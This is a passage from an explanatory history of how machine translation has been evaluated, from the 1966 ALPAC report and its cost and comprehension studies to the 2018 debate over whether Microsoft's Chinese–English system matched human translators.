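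A clear sentence can still be wrong, so he also measured fidelity to the original. Raters read a translated sentence, then the Russian original, and scored how much the original added to or changed what they had understood. A score of 1 meant that they learned nothing new, and 9 meant that the original made all the difference to their understanding, for instance by reversing the meaning, so a high score indicated a poor translation. The students who knew no Russian read a careful new English translation by two Harvard specialists in place of the original.

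The students without Russian, who most resembled the likely users of translations, gave these average scores:

| Translation | Intelligibility (1 to 9) |
|---|---|
| Human, published | 8.30 |
| Human, quick | 8.21 |
| Human, quick | 7.36 |
| Program B | 5.72 |
| Program A | 5.50 |
| Program C | 4.73 |

Every human translation was significantly better than every machine translation. The fidelity scores produced almost the same ranking. Raters took about twice as long to read and score a machine-translated sentence as a human-translated one. Ratings from people who knew Russian were slightly higher but led to the same conclusion.

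One of Carroll's rules helped the human translators by not penalizing them for skipped lines. If any version of a sentence was missing or incomplete through obvious carelessness, he dropped that sentence from all six translations, because he thought an employer could deal with carelessness. The rule could hardly explain a gap of more than a point and a half between the worst human translation and the best program.

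### Why a few chosen sentences can show anything

The machine translations varied much more in quality from sentence to sentence than the human ones did. Some machine-translated sentences scored higher than some human ones, and Carroll printed an example. Its careful English version is "However, by no means every machine may be called an automaton."

| Version | Text | Intelligibility | Added by the original (lower is better) |
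|---|---|---|---|
| Human, published | "However, each machine is far from being called an automaton" | 8.33 | 5.67 |
| Program A | "However, by far not every machine is called automatic machine" | 7.00 | 2.00 |

The published translation reads well but wrongly implies that no machine comes close to being an automaton. The program's clumsy version gives the correct meaning. These scores are from the students who didn't know Russian. The raters who knew Russian even found the program's sentence slightly more intelligible, rating it 8.00 against 7.67 for the published translation.

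Someone could print this sentence to show that a computer had beaten a published translator, or print another from the same passage to show the opposite. The other sentence is about how much automation a mechanism needs to be called an automaton. Program A's translation of it, which includes the words "give/let at present right/law call given/data mechanism", scored 3.67, and the published translation scored 8.00. Both examples are genuine, but readers could not judge from either one how good the program usually was.

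Chosen examples can show that a system is able to do something at least once, but estimating how often it does so takes a random sample, which need not be large. Carroll calculated that 36 random sentences, each rated by three people, would give an average with a standard error (the typical error due to chance) of about 0.17 points. The gap between the worst human translation and the best program was more than nine times that error. He expected his method to distinguish human from machine translation "for a long time to come".

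### How much readers understood

In a news report for *Science*, Nelson (1967) treated ALPAC's findings as a victory for "plain untransistorized man" over the computer. Carroll's scores justify this, but a government analyst might accept the machine's worse translation if it conveyed enough. Testing whether it did required giving readers whole passages and asking what they had learned.

Pfafflin (1965), in *Evaluation of Machine Translations by Reading Comprehension Tests and Subjective Judgments*, had already done this at Bell Telephone Laboratories with an IBM program and a Russian journal of electrical engineering. Engineers answered 41 multiple-choice questions about the passages. Those who had read no translation averaged 14.6 correct answers. Readers who answered from memory got the equivalent of 28.4 right after machine translations and 32.7 after human ones. In a second test, readers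 who could look back at the text got 32.2 and 34.1, and the difference was no longer significant. Of the 43 readers Pfafflin asked about the machine translations, 86 per cent thought them good enough to decide whether to order a better translation, but only 10 per cent thought them adequate in themselves.

Pfafflin also found that the way readers saw the sentences had a large effect on how they judged them:

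| How readers saw the sentences | Human, judged clear | Machine, judged clear | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| In their paragraphs | 79% | 68% | 11 points |
| One at a time, all from one source | 77% | 49% | 28 points |
| One at a time, human and machine mixed | 91% | 39% | 52 points |

All three tests used the same sentences. Readers had less help guessing what a garbled sentence meant when it was out of context, and the machine translations looked worse next to human ones. Only 24 people took part in the test with paragraphs, so its figures are less certain than the others. Carroll had shown his raters isolated sentences, with human and machine translations mixed, partly so that they would see a wide range of quality and keep their standards steady. This probably made the gap between human and machine translation look larger than it would have to someone reading a whole article. It is unlikely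 to have changed which was better, since the human translations also did better in Pfafflin's paragraphs.

The US Air Force paid for a larger reading test. *Comprehensibility of Machine-aided Translations of Russian Scientific Documents* (Orr and Small, 1967) used complete Russian articles in physics, earth sciences and electrical engineering, about 20,000 words in each field. Each article had a human translation, a raw machine translation from FTD and FTD's post-edited version. Orr and Small had 384 graduate students answer multiple-choice questions in their own fields, with the text in front of them. Every student read some articles in each kind of translation, and the order varied between groups so that practice and tiredness would not favour one kind.

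The test was demanding for the machine. An expert had corrected the human translations to make them as good as possible, and a test writer had then based the questions on them. The averages for physics were:

| Physics | Human | Post-edited | Raw output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 83.6% | 81.0% | 75.6% |
| Correct answers per ten minutes | 7.47 | 6.49 | 5.30 |

ALPAC used a preliminary report of this study and told its readers that physicists with raw output were 10 per cent less accurate and 21 per cent slower than those with human translations, and that their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. The last figure matches the fall in correct answers per ten minutes, from 7.47 to 5.30, which combines the other two losses (0.90 × 0.79 ≈ 0.71). The physicists with raw output answered 8 in 100 more questions wrongly and took about 27 per cent longer, but a reader could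 take the 29 per cent figure to mean that they missed more than a quarter of what they would otherwise have understood.

ALPAC's figures for the earth sciences do not match the final study. ALPAC reported that comprehension was 25 per cent lower with raw output and 23 per cent lower with post-edited output, which suggests that editing hardly helped. Orr and Small's published averages imply losses of 32 and 15 per cent, so editing roughly halved the loss. The preliminary report may have had different numbers.

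Orr and Small concluded that raw output was "surprisingly good". ALPAC called it "decipherable for the most part" but sometimes misleading or wrong, and said it made "slow and painful reading". The test results fit both descriptions. A specialist could get most of the information from raw output, but would make about one extra mistake in every twelve questions and would not know where. Whether that was acceptable depended on why the reader wanted the article.

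The tests also differ on reading speed. Raters in Carroll's experiment took twice as long over machine-translated sentences, but people reading whole texts in the other two studies needed only about a quarter more time. According to Hutchins, ALPAC used Carroll's figure when it estimated what raw output cost its readers.

### Counting the corrections

Another way to judge raw output is to count an editor's corrections. IBM gave ALPAC these counts for four translated articles. Post-editors made 164 corrections in the roughly 1,200 words of the best translation, or about one for every seven words, and 538 in the roughly 1,600 words of the worst, or about one for every three. Words with more than one meaning were the largest category of correction in three of the four articles.

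The consultants Arthur D. Little classified 7,573 corrections to FTD's output:

| Problem | Share of corrections |
|---|---|
| Missing "the" or "a" | 19% |
| Other missing words | 16% |
| Wrong words | 26% |
| Wrong word order | 13% |
| Alternatives printed for the editor to choose from | 12% |
| Everything else, including words left in Russian | 15% |

Nearly a fifth of the corrections were for articles, which the 1954 sentences had largely avoided. Bar-Hillel advised that a program should print several equivalents when it could not decide between them. When FTD's program offered two alternatives, both were wrong in about three in ten cases.

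These counts are useful for finding what a program needs to improve, but they are a poor measure of quality. A missing "the" counts as much as a wrong word that reverses the result of an experiment. Yngve made this objection to percentages in 1960. The total also depends on how much each editor likes to change.

### Translating against post-editing

ALPAC then tested whether correcting raw machine output was quicker than translating from scratch. It sent 23 translators two excerpts from *Machine and Thought*. They translated a 1,135-word excerpt in the ordinary way and post-edited a machine translation of a 765-word excerpt. They averaged 8.7 words a minute on both tasks.

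This average combined gains and losses:

| Group | Translating | Post-editing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four fastest translators | 16.3 words a minute | 10.4 | −36% |
| Four slowest translators | 5.3 words a minute | 8.5 | +60% |

ALPAC reported a gain of only 37 per cent for the slow group, apparently because it divided the increase by the post-editing speed instead of the translating speed. It concluded that post-editing would probably waste a skilled translator's abilities but could help a slow one.

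The experiment exaggerates this contrast. Each person translated only one excerpt, so the slowest group probably included some people who were slower than usual that day and would have tended to speed up on any second task. Everyone also post-edited the same excerpt. If it was easier or harder than the one they translated, that difference skews the comparison of average speeds. ALPAC timed the work but did not compare the quality of the finished translations.

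Only one of the 23 said that he seldom needed to look at the Russian. Eight said they almost had to translate the original to edit the output properly. These answers count against Bar-Hillel's early hope that post-editors would need to know only English and the subject.

Eight translators found post-editing harder than translating, eight found it easier, and most of the rest saw no difference. Many called it tedious, though several said that the machine output helped with technical terms. Hutchins criticises ALPAC for emphasising the negative side of an inconclusive study. In the body of its report, the committee quoted at length a physicist who had spent at least as much time editing as he would have spent translating. It also mentioned that, by FTD's own figures, its staff post-edited faster than they translated.

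### Ranking the government's translations

The committee also compared FTD's translations with those of the Joint Publications Research Service (JPRS), a government service that used human contract translators. ALPAC took five recent translations from each, removed the identifying marks, and sent them to six science editors and the owner of a translation agency. These seven judges ranked the ten translations from best to worst by how well they read. ALPAC gave 100 points for each first place, 90 for each second, and so on down to 10.

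JPRS received 2,350 points and FTD 1,500. The editors agreed fairly well, so the ranking did not just reflect individual taste. But the editors judged only five translations from each service, each of a different document, on subjects from brucellosis to lasers. If the two services had been equally good, a difference this large would have occurred by chance about 10 to 15 per cent of the time. Carroll, who did the statistics, reported that the evidence was too weak to rule out chance with any confidence.

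Another problem with FTD's total is that one of its five entries was an unedited rough draft by a human translator, which ALPAC had included deliberately. It came last by a wide margin, with 80 points. The four post-edited machine translations averaged 355 points, against 470 for JPRS, so the human draft accounts for about a third of the gap between the services' averages.

In the main text of its report, ALPAC called the JPRS translations "superior" without mentioning the significance test. That judgement may well have been correct, since a test with so few documents can easily miss a real difference. But the ranking alone did not show that the translations were superior, and the editors had judged only how the English read, not whether it was accurate.

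### The 1954 sentences as a yardstick

The committee printed four systems' translations of parts of an article on space biology so that readers could judge the raw output. It included the opening paragraph and one from the middle for all four systems, and the last paragraph for three. This was fairer than picking the best or worst passages, though ALPAC did not explain how it chose the article. A few words from the middle paragraph show how the systems differed. Capitals mark words that a program left in Russian.

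| System | Guinea pigs | Onion | Serotonin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunker-Ramo, where Garvin now worked | "guinea pigs" | "onion/bow" | "serotonin" |
| Computer Concepts | "sea SVINKI" | "LUK" | "SEROTONINA" |
| FTD | "guinea pig" | "onion/bow" | "gray-fineness" |
| Euratom, using Georgetown's system | "the maritime piglets" | "LUK" | "SEROTONINA" |

The Russian for "guinea pig" literally means "sea piglet", and "luk" can mean an onion or an archer's bow. FTD's program apparently had no dictionary entry for "serotonin" and split the word into two parts that look like the Russian for "gray" and "fineness". A biologist might work out "sea SVINKI" from a list of laboratory animals, but would have no way to tell that "gray-fineness in blood" refers to a chemical.

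ALPAC then printed eleven sentences from the Georgetown–IBM experiment, such as "TNT is produced from coal". It told readers they would find the comparison "instructive", since the older sentences were more readable. It concluded that early translations of simple or selected text were "as deceptively encouraging" as later translations of general scientific text were "uniformly discouraging".

Hutchins suggests that this comparison may be "a major flaw" in ALPAC's method. Garvin had built the 1954 glossary around the demonstration's sentences, whereas the later programs were meant for general use and had to translate an article that nobody had prepared them for. ALPAC also did not mention that two of the four later systems, those of Bunker-Ramo and Computer Concepts, were still experimental. In his later history of the demonstration, Hutchins objects that the committee used a showcase system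 as a "touchstone" for judging systems built for real work.

The criticism is partly unfair, because ALPAC warned readers against the 1954 results. It described the text as "simple, or selected", and added in a footnote that excellent output from such text had no practical significance. But it did not explain that the linguists had fitted the codes to the sentences. A reader who did not know this could easily conclude that machine translation had got worse after ten years of research.

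The two sets of samples cannot show whether machine translation had improved, because they are translations of different texts. A fair test would have run the old and new programs on the same article. The 1954 program had 250 dictionary entries, so it would have lacked most of the words in the article on space biology.

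## What ALPAC concluded about cost and need, and what followed

ALPAC accepted two grounds for government support of machine translation research. The research could be intellectually challenging and relevant to an agency's work, or it could clearly promise to cut costs, improve performance or meet an operational need. The first ground could have justified support however bad the translations were. But the committee decided that the agencies had mostly funded the research on the second ground, so it also had to find out who needed more translations and what they were already paying for them.

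### Whether translators were scarce

ALPAC found a surplus of translators, although much of the early case for machine translation had assumed a shortage. The US Employment Service in Washington listed 523 translators and had no current requests for a full-time one. JPRS had 4,000 under contract, used about 300 of them in an average month, and could double its output immediately. A shortage would normally have pushed translators' pay up, but federal translators earned about $6,850 a year, while the median for government scientists was $9,000.

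ALPAC also followed up a complaint from 45 information centres, most of them run by the government, which had told a committee of the House of Representatives that a lack of translators limited their work. ALPAC asked them again and received 25 replies. Nine clearly repeated the complaint, but seven of those blamed a lack of authorised posts, and only one blamed a lack of qualified people. ALPAC concluded that this was a problem for the agencies' budgets, not for research.

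The government spent about $13 million a year on translation, and the country as a whole about $22 million. Machine translation research had received roughly $20 million, more than the government spent on translation in a year. ALPAC was puzzled that anyone would spend so much to mechanise "a small and already economically depressed industry".

ALPAC even suspected that too much was being translated. In a 1962 study, referees for American journals judged translated Soviet articles as if they were submissions. The referees would have accepted 76 per cent of the articles from a cancer journal, but only 31 per cent from a physiology journal and 23 per cent from a biophysics journal. ALPAC also noted that scientists who relied heavily on Soviet work could learn to read Russian in their own field in 200 hours or less. It saw "no emergency in the field of translation", and no sense in meeting "some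 nonexistent need through nonexistent machine translation".

The evidence about translators is stronger than the evidence about readers, which shows only what people asked for at the prices and delays of the time. Dostert had suggested in 1952 that the workload adjusted to the number of translators. ALPAC knew of one programme where requests were five times what it could supply. The programme paid for translations abroad with foreign currency from sales of surplus American crops. The committee dismissed this evidence on the grounds that "the demand for almost any free commodity is insatiable". That is a fair objection to counting requests, but it doesn't establish how many people would have paid a low price for a quick, rough translation.

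For intelligence work, ALPAC thought it decisive that no agency was asking for more money for human translation. It had heard that analysts had no time to read more than they already received. The survey for IBM that Congress saw in 1960 was a weaker test of need because it counted the agencies' requirements, which they could state at no expense.

### What each service charged

The National Academy of Sciences printed prices for four ways of getting a Russian document into English:

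| Service | Price per 1,000 Russian words |
|---|---|
| FTD's own translators | $40 |
| FTD's post-edited machine translation | $36 |
| FTD's outside contractors | $33 |
| JPRS | $21.60 |

JPRS charged $16 per 1,000 words of English. An English translation has more words than the Russian original, partly because English needs articles, so ALPAC allowed 1.35 English words for each Russian one, which made the JPRS rate $21.60 per 1,000 Russian words. ALPAC used this conversion in its cost estimates, but apparently not when it wrote that JPRS could do FTD's work "for less than half the price". With the conversion, JPRS charged about 60 per cent of what FTD's machine translations cost.

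The real cost gap was wider than that, because the JPRS price included overheads but the FTD figure left out both overheads and equipment. JPRS also guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days, while FTD took months. ALPAC had good reason to wonder why the Air Force did not simply use JPRS.

ALPAC estimated that translating 50,000 Russian words a day would take 25 in-house translators, or 22 people with a machine, of whom 14 would be post-editors who knew Russian. The committee remarked that an agency "might as well hire a few more translators". The machine would have reduced the number of Russian readers needed by eleven, which would have been valuable if such people had been hard to find.

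### The savings formula

Raw output was much cheaper, at $7.63 per 1,000 Russian words, more than half of it for typing in the Russian. But readers got through it more slowly, and their time cost money too. ALPAC put the two together in a formula:

S = CH − CM − WN(TM − TH)

S is the saving from using raw machine output, in dollars per 1,000 words. CH and CM are the costs of human and machine translation, W is the cost of an hour of a reader's time, and N is the number of readers. TM and TH are the hours a reader needs for 1,000 words of machine and human translation.

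ALPAC used the JPRS price of $21.60 for CH and $7.63 for CM, and valued a reader's time at $10 an hour. A reader needed 0.08 hours for 1,000 words of good English. ALPAC doubled this to 0.16 for raw machine output because Carroll's raters had spent twice as long on it. These numbers reduce the formula to S = 13.97 − 0.80N. Each reader reduces the saving by 80 cents, so machine translation is cheaper for up to 17 readers and more expensive for 18 or more.

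| Readers | Saving according to the formula | Saving that ALPAC printed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $13.17 | $13.17 |
| 17 | $0.37 | $0.37 |
| 18 | −$0.43 | −$0.43 |
| 80 | −$50.03 | −$40.13 |
| 175 | −$126.03 | −$127.03 |
| 615 | −$478.03 | −$478.13 |

The last three printed results do not follow from the formula. These errors don't affect the conclusion, since raw output does much worse either way, but the formula's inputs matter more. ALPAC divided a salary of $12,000 by 220 working days and got $60 a day instead of $54.55. Using the correct figure moves the break-even point to between 19 and 20 readers.

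Reading time makes a much bigger difference. In the Air Force's comprehension test, physicists reading whole articles took only about 27 per cent longer with raw machine output. If ALPAC had used that figure, the extra time would have cost about 22 cents per reader, and the machine would have been cheaper for up to about 65 readers. It would still have been more expensive for a document with 175 readers.

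ALPAC chose 175 because one agency routinely made that many copies of a translation from the open literature, which made up about 90 per cent of the documents it translated. The 615 was an estimate by the consultants Arthur D. Little of how many Air Force research staff would be interested in an average document. Neither figure is a count of actual readers. ALPAC recommended a study to guard against "translations that are never read", but in its own calculation it assumed that somebody reads every copy in full.

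The committee then applied the formula to an imaginary agency whose 50 analysts each read 1,000 words of translated Russian a day, or 11 million words a year in total. It calculated that using raw output would lose $1,257,597, assuming that 90 per cent of those words each had 175 readers. But if 50 analysts read 11 million words in total, each word has only one reader on average. With one reader, the formula gives a saving of $13.17 per 1,000 words, or about $145,000 a year. The loss makes sense only if the translations circulated widely outside the agency.

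This does not show that raw output saved money, because the formula omits the cost of readers' mistakes and the $7.63 excludes the cost of the computer. ALPAC presented its estimates "with diffidence" and asked for better ones. It conceded that raw output might be economical for documents with few readers, but thought there were too few such documents to justify running a computer. Bar-Hillel's rough calculation in 1962 had pointed to the same conclusion.

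### The verdict and the advice

ALPAC concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". The committee allowed that someone might achieve it suddenly, but thought this very unlikely. It printed a letter from Yngve, who agreed that machine translation served no useful purpose without post-editing and was probably uneconomical with it. He was still convinced that full automation would come, but said it was "anybody's guess" how soon researchers would have the necessary knowledge.

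The committee was more hopeful about computer aids for human translators. At a West German armed forces agency in Mannheim, translators underlined the English terms they wanted help with, and a computer printed the German equivalents in the order they occurred in the text. When the agency tested this on four translators, they took 66 per cent longer on average without the printed list and made a third fewer errors with it.

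ALPAC was less strict with this evidence than with the evidence for machine translation. If translation takes 66 per cent more time without the list, it takes 40 per cent less with it, but ALPAC assumed a saving of about 50 per cent in its cost estimate, citing both Mannheim and a similar service in Luxembourg. It also rated the quality of such translations "excellent", above ordinary human translation, based on one small test by the agency that used the system.

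ALPAC's formal recommendations covered practical work on translation, such as finding where delays arose, testing quality and producing better glossaries. They also covered computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, which ALPAC wanted the government to support as science and not judge by its use to translators.

Before the report was published, some people feared that readers would take it as a reason to stop funding computational linguistics as well, so Pierce wrote a statement to prevent this. He proposed that the National Science Foundation support four or five centres at $600,000 or $700,000 a year each, for a total of $2.5 to $3 million. He wanted large projects because small ones had misled researchers. The total was more than the government's average annual spending on machine translation, so ALPAC was not recommending that it spend less on language research.

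The government adopted ALPAC's recommendations except for the increase in long-term research on computational linguistics, according to Slocum's *A Survey of Machine Translation* (1985). In another article, Slocum (1985) added that spending on this research fell. People also forgot that ALPAC had recommended the increase. The blog post *These can be aptly compared with the challenges, problems, and insights* (2008) takes its title from Pierce's comparison of linguistics with particle physics. Its author went back to ALPAC's report to prepare a survey and was surprised to find a positive message.

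### What the critics said

Many people in the field condemned ALPAC as biased and short-sighted. The most substantial criticism is of its narrow scope. Hutchins faults it for considering only the needs of American scientists and government agencies, which in practice meant translation from Russian into English. American scientists could read most of the world's physics in English, but ALPAC ignored commerce and industry, where a Japanese exporter, for example, had to supply manuals in the customer's language. It also ignored countries that had to work in several languages.

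Bernard Scott, whose company Logos sold translation software, attended a 1989 conference in Japan that spent a whole day on ALPAC. In *Letters to the Editor*, Scott (1990) reported hearing that Japan translated over 200 million pages a year and that the market was worth $6 billion. By comparison, ALPAC had examined $13 million in government spending on translation.

Scott thought that the Japanese systems' raw output was probably not much better than what ALPAC had rejected. Fujitsu had installed its system at more than 300 sites, but only a tenth of them used it, and one user said that it translated "baby sentences" very well. Users still reported cutting their translation costs by 30 to 40 per cent. Scott had an interest in defending the technology, which makes the admission about Fujitsu's customers more credible. If Scott was right about the quality, Japan and ALPAC disagreed mainly because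 Japan had far more to translate.

Scott also complained that ALPAC never asked how to improve the existing systems. The committee had just heard that ten years of work had not produced usable output, so it could reasonably answer that researchers had been trying to improve them all along. Hutchins criticises ALPAC but agrees that it was right to be sceptical, because the quality of the translations was poor and did not seem to justify the money.

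Another criticism is that ALPAC gave too little weight to people who wanted a rough idea of a document quickly. The Georgetown system had been running at Oak Ridge and at Euratom, the European atomic energy agency, since about 1964. Slocum describes its output as quite poor but says it suited people scanning physics papers to see what was in them, because the alternatives were a slow, expensive human translation or none at all. Euratom kept the system until 1976 and Oak Ridge until at least 1979.

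ALPAC had looked for evidence of this kind. It knew of two attempts to give analysts raw output and wrote that neither had been satisfactory. At FTD, according to Arthur D. Little, readers had generally disliked the translations until post-editors began correcting them. Machine translation researchers were partly to blame for the lack of better evidence. *History and Present State of Machine Translation* says they had given "virtually no serious consideration" to how people could use imperfect output economically, because most of them assumed the goal was to match human translators. They had also ignored what professional translators could have taught them.

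### A test with scientists in Britain

The National Physical Laboratory in Teddington carried out the kind of study that ALPAC lacked. Its project to translate Russian scientific papers into English had just ended, and the team wanted to know whether the raw output would have been useful to its intended readers. *An evaluation of the usefulness of machine translations* reported the results in 1967.

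The team invited working scientists to send in Russian papers from their own specialities, preferably in physics, electronics or electrical engineering. In return for a free translation, the scientists would say how useful it was. The readers therefore chose the texts, which Lukjanow's demonstrators had refused to allow at the same laboratory in 1961. Most of the scientists knew little or no Russian. Because they received whole papers rather than isolated sentences, they could skip what did not matter and use one passage to make sense of another.

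The team received 44 papers and translated 28 in full before the laboratory scrapped its computer. It excluded seven of the 28 because the subject was unsuitable, the translation came too late or an older version of the program had produced it. It ended up with 34 usable comments on 19 papers, including some second opinions from other specialists. Four members of the team independently graded each comment on a scale from "useless" to "fully adequate", and their grades agreed well.

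The average grade fell between "fair", meaning that readers spent a good deal of time on a text and were still unsure of its meaning, and "mostly very good", meaning that only a few sentences were obscure. The lowest grades came from impatient professional translators. One reader found the unusual style easier with practice. Another noticed that a published human translation had mistakenly reversed the meaning of a passage, an error the machine had not made.

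The readers had many complaints. When the program could not choose between translations, it printed them one above the other, and two choices in a row could be baffling. For example, a Russian phrase that often means "results in" came out as "occurs" or "results" followed by "in" or "with". But only two readers objected to having to choose, which supports Bar-Hillel's view that visible uncertainty is better than errors that read smoothly.

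The team concluded that there was "a real demand for translations of this quality". This supports the critics on one point, since specialists found raw output useful when they had picked the article themselves. But the translations were free, so the finding does not show that specialists would have paid for them, and ALPAC had already explained why it distrusted demand for free things. The scientists had also volunteered, so they were probably more interested than most, and the people who graded their comments had built the system. Several readers said machine translation would have to be cheaper and faster than human translation before it attracted them. The team was sure it would be, but had not studied the costs.

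### How much of the decline ALPAC caused

Hutchins writes that for years after the report an interest in machine translation was "almost shameful". The report's influence reached Europe and the Soviet Union, and the fear of another one lasted a long time. A panel at a computational linguistics conference in 1984 took its title from the question in King (1984), in *When Is the Next ALPAC Report Due?*

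Funding for machine translation had started to fall before the report came out in November 1966. The Air Force cut its spending from $2,045,000 in fiscal year 1964 to $680,000 in 1965. Projects ended at the universities of Washington and Michigan in 1962, at Harvard in 1964 and at MIT in 1965, and Georgetown received no funding after 1963. The sponsors had set up ALPAC because they were worried about the lack of progress, and some may have held back money while they waited for its advice.

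The Air Force's cut is also hard to interpret because Hutchins thinks that perhaps two-thirds of its grants paid for computer equipment, so the fall in 1965 could partly reflect the end of a purchase. He also excludes from ALPAC's $20 million total three conferences, the committee's own costs, a group in Cambridge, England, and linguistic research in Pennsylvania that was not really about translation. He estimates that American agencies spent $12 to $13 million on American machine translation research, which ALPAC would still have found a poor return.

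Some work continued after 1966, at Wayne State University in Detroit until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. Slocum counts three projects with US government money at the start of 1973 and none by late 1975. ALPAC appears to have deepened and prolonged a decline that had already begun. Its largest effect was probably to discourage new proposals by making the field disreputable, an effect that lists of grants cannot show.

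### SYSTRAN and the weather reports

The Air Force never followed ALPAC's suggestion to rely on JPRS. In 1970 it replaced the IBM translator at FTD with another machine translation system, SYSTRAN. Its designer, Peter Toma, had worked at Georgetown and then founded Computer Concepts. ALPAC had sampled four programs, including an experimental one from Computer Concepts that Hutchins thinks was a forerunner of SYSTRAN.

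SYSTRAN grew mainly by adding to its dictionaries, and FTD's eventually held more than a million entries. Updating the dictionaries could make translations worse, a weakness Garvin's codes also had in 1954. Slocum cites a 1978 study in which updates made translations worse three times for every seven times they improved them, although stricter checks later seem to have helped.

The European Commission bought an English–French version of SYSTRAN in 1976 and found the supplied dictionary almost useless for its own documents. Early evaluations were negative, but the Commission persisted because it had more to translate than its staff could manage. By the early 1980s, about 20 of its translators in Luxembourg were routinely post-editing SYSTRAN's output. They handled around 1,000 pages a month, a useful but modest volume.

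Canada had the clearest success. The government had to publish weather forecasts in English and French, and the work was so dull that translators stayed for an average of six months. A chance remark by one of them led researchers at the University of Montreal to build METEO, a program that translated only weather forecasts. It was in daily use by 1977. Forecasters already wrote in a narrow style with a small vocabulary, so a small grammar could cover nearly everything they wrote.

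METEO translated about 24,000 words a day. It got 90 to 95 per cent of its input right and passed the rest to a person, usually because of a misspelling, a garbled transmission or a missing word. The translators came to trust it enough to stop checking its output, and they began to stay in the job for years. Like the 1954 system, METEO worked only on a narrow range of sentences. But it had to translate whatever the forecasters wrote that day, and it could recognise most of the sentences it couldn't translate.

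The same group then tried translating aircraft maintenance manuals, where long strings of nouns caused trouble. When the government tested the system, machine translation cost 6 cents a word and post-editing another 10. Human translation cost 8 cents and revision 4. Machine translation was a third more expensive overall (16 cents against 12), again because of post-editing. The project closed in 1981.

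Other users made machine translation economical by controlling how the source texts were written. Xerox had its technical writers follow a fixed vocabulary and strict style rules, and reported that most manuals then took a fifth of the time to translate. By 1984, according to Slocum, machines were translating about half a million pages a year worldwide. Most of the new demand came from companies and governments that had to publish in several languages, a need ALPAC had not considered.

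### Translation from statistics

Until the end of the 1980s, nearly all systems depended on rules that people wrote. Then a group at IBM built Candide without grammar rules, using the English and French versions of the Canadian parliament's proceedings. Hutchins's *Machine Translation over Fifty Years* describes how the program first matched corresponding phrases and words in the two versions. It then calculated how likely each word in one language was to correspond to a particular word or words in the other, and used these probabilities to translate.

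Almost half of the phrases Candide translated matched the official version, said the same thing in slightly different words, or were equally legitimate translations. This result astonished researchers who had spent years writing grammars, though it would not have satisfied a reader of the proceedings. It also revived the statistical approach Weaver had proposed in 1949.

Candide supported Pierce's call for large-scale work, since the IBM group needed a very large collection of text. But it counted against ALPAC's expectation that progress would come from a deeper understanding of language, because the group borrowed its methods from speech recognition and did without linguistic theory. The government never paid for the programme Pierce proposed, so nobody knows whether it would have produced good translations sooner.

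The readers whose existence ALPAC had doubted also appeared in the 1990s. Hutchins (2005) recounts in *The history of machine translation in a nutshell* that websites such as AltaVista began to offer instant translation of web pages and email. They mostly ran older rule-based systems, which statistical methods and then neural networks later replaced. The output was often crude, but people used it to learn roughly what a page was about, and they would never have hired a translator for that.

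## Claims that machine translation matches human translators

In the mid-2010s neural networks replaced the statistical systems. They learned from millions of sentences paired with their translations, and their output read much more smoothly. The companies that built them soon began to compare this output with human translation. Google wrote in 2016 that its new system was "bridging the gap between human and machine translation". In 2018 the translation company SDL announced that it had "cracked" Russian to English, the task of the 1954 demonstration, with "near perfect" quality. The claim with the most evidence behind it came from Microsoft in March 2018.

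### Microsoft's test

Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018), in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, claimed that their system had reached human parity. They defined a system as reaching parity on a set of texts if raters' scores for its translations do not differ statistically significantly from their scores for human translations. They did not claim that the system made no errors or that the result would hold for other languages or subjects, and they acknowledged that similar earlier announcements had been "overly optimistic".

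The test used 2,001 news sentences from the 2017 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs a yearly contest between translation systems. Microsoft hired bilingual crowd workers online to rate the translations. They saw one Chinese sentence at a time with one English translation, and moved a slider between 0 and 100 to show how accurately the English conveyed the meaning. This measure was simpler than Carroll's two nine-point scales.

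| Translation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's best research system | 69.0 |
| Human, from scratch | 68.5 |
| Human, post-editing Google Translate | 67.3 |
| Sogou, the best system at WMT in 2017 | 62.3 |
| Human, supplied by WMT | 62.1 |
| Microsoft's public service, October 2017 | 56.0 |
| Google's public service, October 2017 | 54.1 |

The research system, which combined the output of several models, was statistically tied with the human translation made from scratch. Microsoft's public service scored 12.5 points below that translation.

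If parity is defined as the absence of a significant difference, a small or careless test can easily miss a real one. To guard against this, Hassan and colleagues collected at least 1,827 scores for each translation, but they did so by having largely the same 15 raters score the same sample of sentences three times. They also tested three other samples once each. In all three, the human translation averaged higher than every Microsoft research system, by 0.4 to 2.1 points over the best of them, though none of these differences was significant.

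### Single sentences and whole articles

Two groups of researchers repeated the comparison that summer with Microsoft's own translations. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, suspected that raters had missed the system's mistakes because they saw only one sentence at a time. They recruited professional translators with nearly 14 years' experience on average and showed them the human and machine versions side by side. Half also saw the Chinese original and chose the version that conveyed its meaning better. The others saw only the English versions and chose the one written in better English.

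| What the translators saw | Preferred human | Preferred machine |
|---|---|---|
| Single sentences, with the Chinese | 86 | 103 |
| Whole articles, with the Chinese | 104 | 74 |
| Single sentences, English only | 106 | 66 |
| Whole articles, English only | 99 | 44 |

When the translators checked single sentences against the Chinese, they had no significant preference between the human and machine versions, which agrees with Microsoft's result. They significantly preferred the human version in the other three conditions. The statistical test somewhat overstates the certainty of these results because it treats each judgment as independent, although several translators judged the same articles.

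One short article was about an app whose name means "WeChat Move the Car". The human translator used that name throughout. Microsoft's system translated each sentence separately and called the app "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A rater who sees only one of these sentences might accept the name, but someone reading the whole article would be unsure whether the names referred to the same app.

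In the 1960s, isolating sentences had the opposite effect, making garbled machine translations look worse to Pfafflin's readers. By 2018 the sentences were rarely garbled, and many of the remaining errors were inconsistencies that showed up only in context.

Translators who saw only the English preferred the human version even for single sentences, so context does not fully explain the preference. Läubli and colleagues had expected smooth English to be the system's strength. They suggest that its translations were more literal, and that raters who could see the Chinese, most of whom were native Chinese speakers, were more tolerant of this.

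### Chinese that began as English

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, criticised the test material because only half of its 2,001 sentences came from Chinese news. The other half came from English news that WMT had paid people to translate into Chinese, so Microsoft's system was translating them back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, and the original Chinese had a 13 per cent higher ratio of distinct words to total words than the translated Chinese.

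The group asked two professional translators and three bilingual researchers to rank the human, Microsoft and Google translations of 49 articles, and let them see the neighbouring sentences. The group then turned the rankings into ratings, much as chess players are rated from the results of their games.

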